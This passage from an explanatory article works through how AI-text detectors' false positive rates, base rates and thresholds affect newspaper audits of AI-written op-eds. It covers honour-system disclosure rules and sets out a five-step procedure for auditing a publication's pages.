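How much a false positive rate matters depends on how many human-written texts the detector examines. In the newspaper survey, Pangram labelled roughly 170,000 articles as human-written and flagged 17,059. Of the 310 guest columns, it labelled 260 as human-written and flagged 50. The table shows how many wrong flags each rate would produce.

The lowest rate is Pangram's own figure for news, for which Russell and colleagues cite the company's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. A Pangram spokesperson gave Albergotti a rate ten times higher, without limiting it to news.

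| False positive rate | Source of the rate | Wrong flags in the newspaper survey | Share of the survey's flags | Wrong flags among the guest columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram, for news | 2 | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| 0.01% | Company spokesperson | 17 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | Op-eds from before ChatGPT | 170 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1% | GPTZero on news in 2025 | 1,700 | 10% | 2.6 |

The survey's main finding would hold even at the worst of these error rates. Subtracting 1,700 wrong flags lowers the share of articles with signs of AI from 9.1% to 8.2%, which still leaves thousands of articles. Semafor's count would fall from 50 to about 47.

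Subtracting the expected false positives from the total doesn't help an individual writer who was wrongly flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is excellent for a survey, about 170 of the flagged newspaper articles would be human work, and the results wouldn't show which ones. A list of names based on those flags would falsely accuse up to 170 people.

The risk that a flag is wrong also depends on how common AI text is in the writing being tested. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% examines 10,000 articles, 900 of which contain AI text. It finds all 900 and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 9,100, so about 1% of its flags are wrong. Now suppose the same detector examines 10,000 columns by veteran columnists, only 10 of which contain AI text. It finds all 10 and wrongly flags about 10 others, so about half of the flagged columns are human work. A flag is therefore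 far weaker evidence against the columnists, even though the detector is equally good in both cases.

People who already suspect a writer may test everything she has published. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written columns and its errors are independent, an honest columnist with 200 columns has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag. The errors may well not be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one column for the writer's style will probably flag others for the same reason. Ten flagged columns by one person are therefore less than ten times as convincing as one. It helps to test the same writer's columns from before 2022, as the study of ten reporters did, since a detector that mistakes her style for AI should flag those too. But writers change over the years, as Alpert said he had.

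Changing the score at which a detector flags a text usually reduces either false positives or missed AI text, but increases the other. Jabarian and Imas recommend deciding first how many false positives are tolerable, then setting the threshold to stay below that limit. An editor choosing which submissions to ask about can accept a fair number of false positives, since an honest writer loses only a few minutes answering. No threshold is strict enough to justify dropping a contributor on the score alone, because the score can't distinguish an AI draft from a heavy edit by an aide.

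### When disclosure depends on honour

Most disclosure rules depend on writers to report their own AI use, and the audits suggest that few do. City & State had relied on what its opinion editor, Peter Sterne, called "the honor system". After New York Focus's inquiry, City & State added disclosures to the five articles whose authors had acknowledged using AI, and Sterne said he planned to run every future submission through an AI detector.

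A signed promise may not be enough to ensure that writers disclose AI use. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applicants to an American master's programme in public policy, who had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from before ChatGPT, and there was no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. The admissions office didn't run the essays through a detector, so applicants who signed falsely took little risk. Applicants have more reason to cheat than most op-ed writers, but a newspaper that asks for a signature and never checks is using much the same system.

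The New York politicians' answers are more encouraging. Nine of them admitted using AI when a reporter asked about a particular article, and so did Druckenmiller. Some may have admitted it only because they knew about the detector result, in which case occasional checks would make the routine answers more honest too. The five who weren't sure show that an honour system also needs somebody who knows whether AI was used. However honest they were, they couldn't have signed an accurate disclosure, because nobody in their offices had kept track of who used what.

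An audit also needs a rule that people can follow. Assemblymember Landon Dais's office used AI to cut more than 800 words from an op-ed after the Daily News asked for a shorter version. A busy aide could easily regard that as formatting. If the newspaper had asked about AI when it requested the cut, the office would probably have answered truthfully.

### How to run an audit

A newsroom can audit its own pages, and a press council or a university can audit several newspapers. The procedure below separates text that looks AI-generated from text whose author has confirmed using AI.

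1. Draw a random sample, and decide beforehand what it represents. At the 9% rate in the newspaper survey, an auditor needs about 2,200 articles to find 200 flagged ones. Guest columns, staff reporting and syndicated copy should go into separate groups, because their rates differ so much. The auditor should save a dated copy of each page, since publications sometimes add a disclosure after someone asks about it.

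2. Run the detector with its version and threshold fixed in advance. Long quotations should be tested separately from the reporter's own text, and very short items left out, because detectors make more mistakes on them. The auditor should also test articles that the same newspaper published before November 2022. If the detector flags none of 3,000, its false positive rate there is probably below 0.1%. A new test is necessary whenever the detector or the popular models change.

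3. Read for disclosure. This means checking every place where a newspaper can disclose AI use, including boxes that readers must open and the page's metadata. The auditor should record a disclosure on the article separately from a general notice elsewhere. The readers should also get some unflagged articles, without being told which are which. That stops them from searching harder in the suspicious ones, and it may turn up disclosed AI text that the detector missed.

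4. Ask the author, and anyone else who worked on the piece, before publishing anything about it. "Who wrote the first draft, and what software did anyone use on it?" will get more useful answers than an accusation with a percentage attached. The auditor can mention the detector result afterwards and ask for notes or earlier drafts. If the paper supplies the text as the contributor submitted it, testing that version as well will show whether the flagged passages arrived later.

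5. Record disputed cases as disputed. The results should list how many authors confirmed AI use, denied it, didn't know or didn't reply, as New York Focus did. A denial doesn't make the flag wrong, and silence doesn't make it right.

Even an experienced editor can be wrong about whether a piece was written with AI, so an editor's opinion is weak grounds for settling a disputed case. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge whether essays sounded like AI. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. Editors can also miss AI use. Akum Norder, who edits opinion at the Albany Times Union, didn't suspect AI in an op-ed by the city's mayor because the first draft contained punctuation errors and resembled the mayor's four earlier pieces. The mayor's office later acknowledged that it had used AI.

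Saved drafts are much better evidence. If an author has none and still denies using AI, the auditor should leave the author's name out of the published results. The article can still count towards the total of flagged articles without a disclosure, since that total is accurate whether or not the author is telling the truth.
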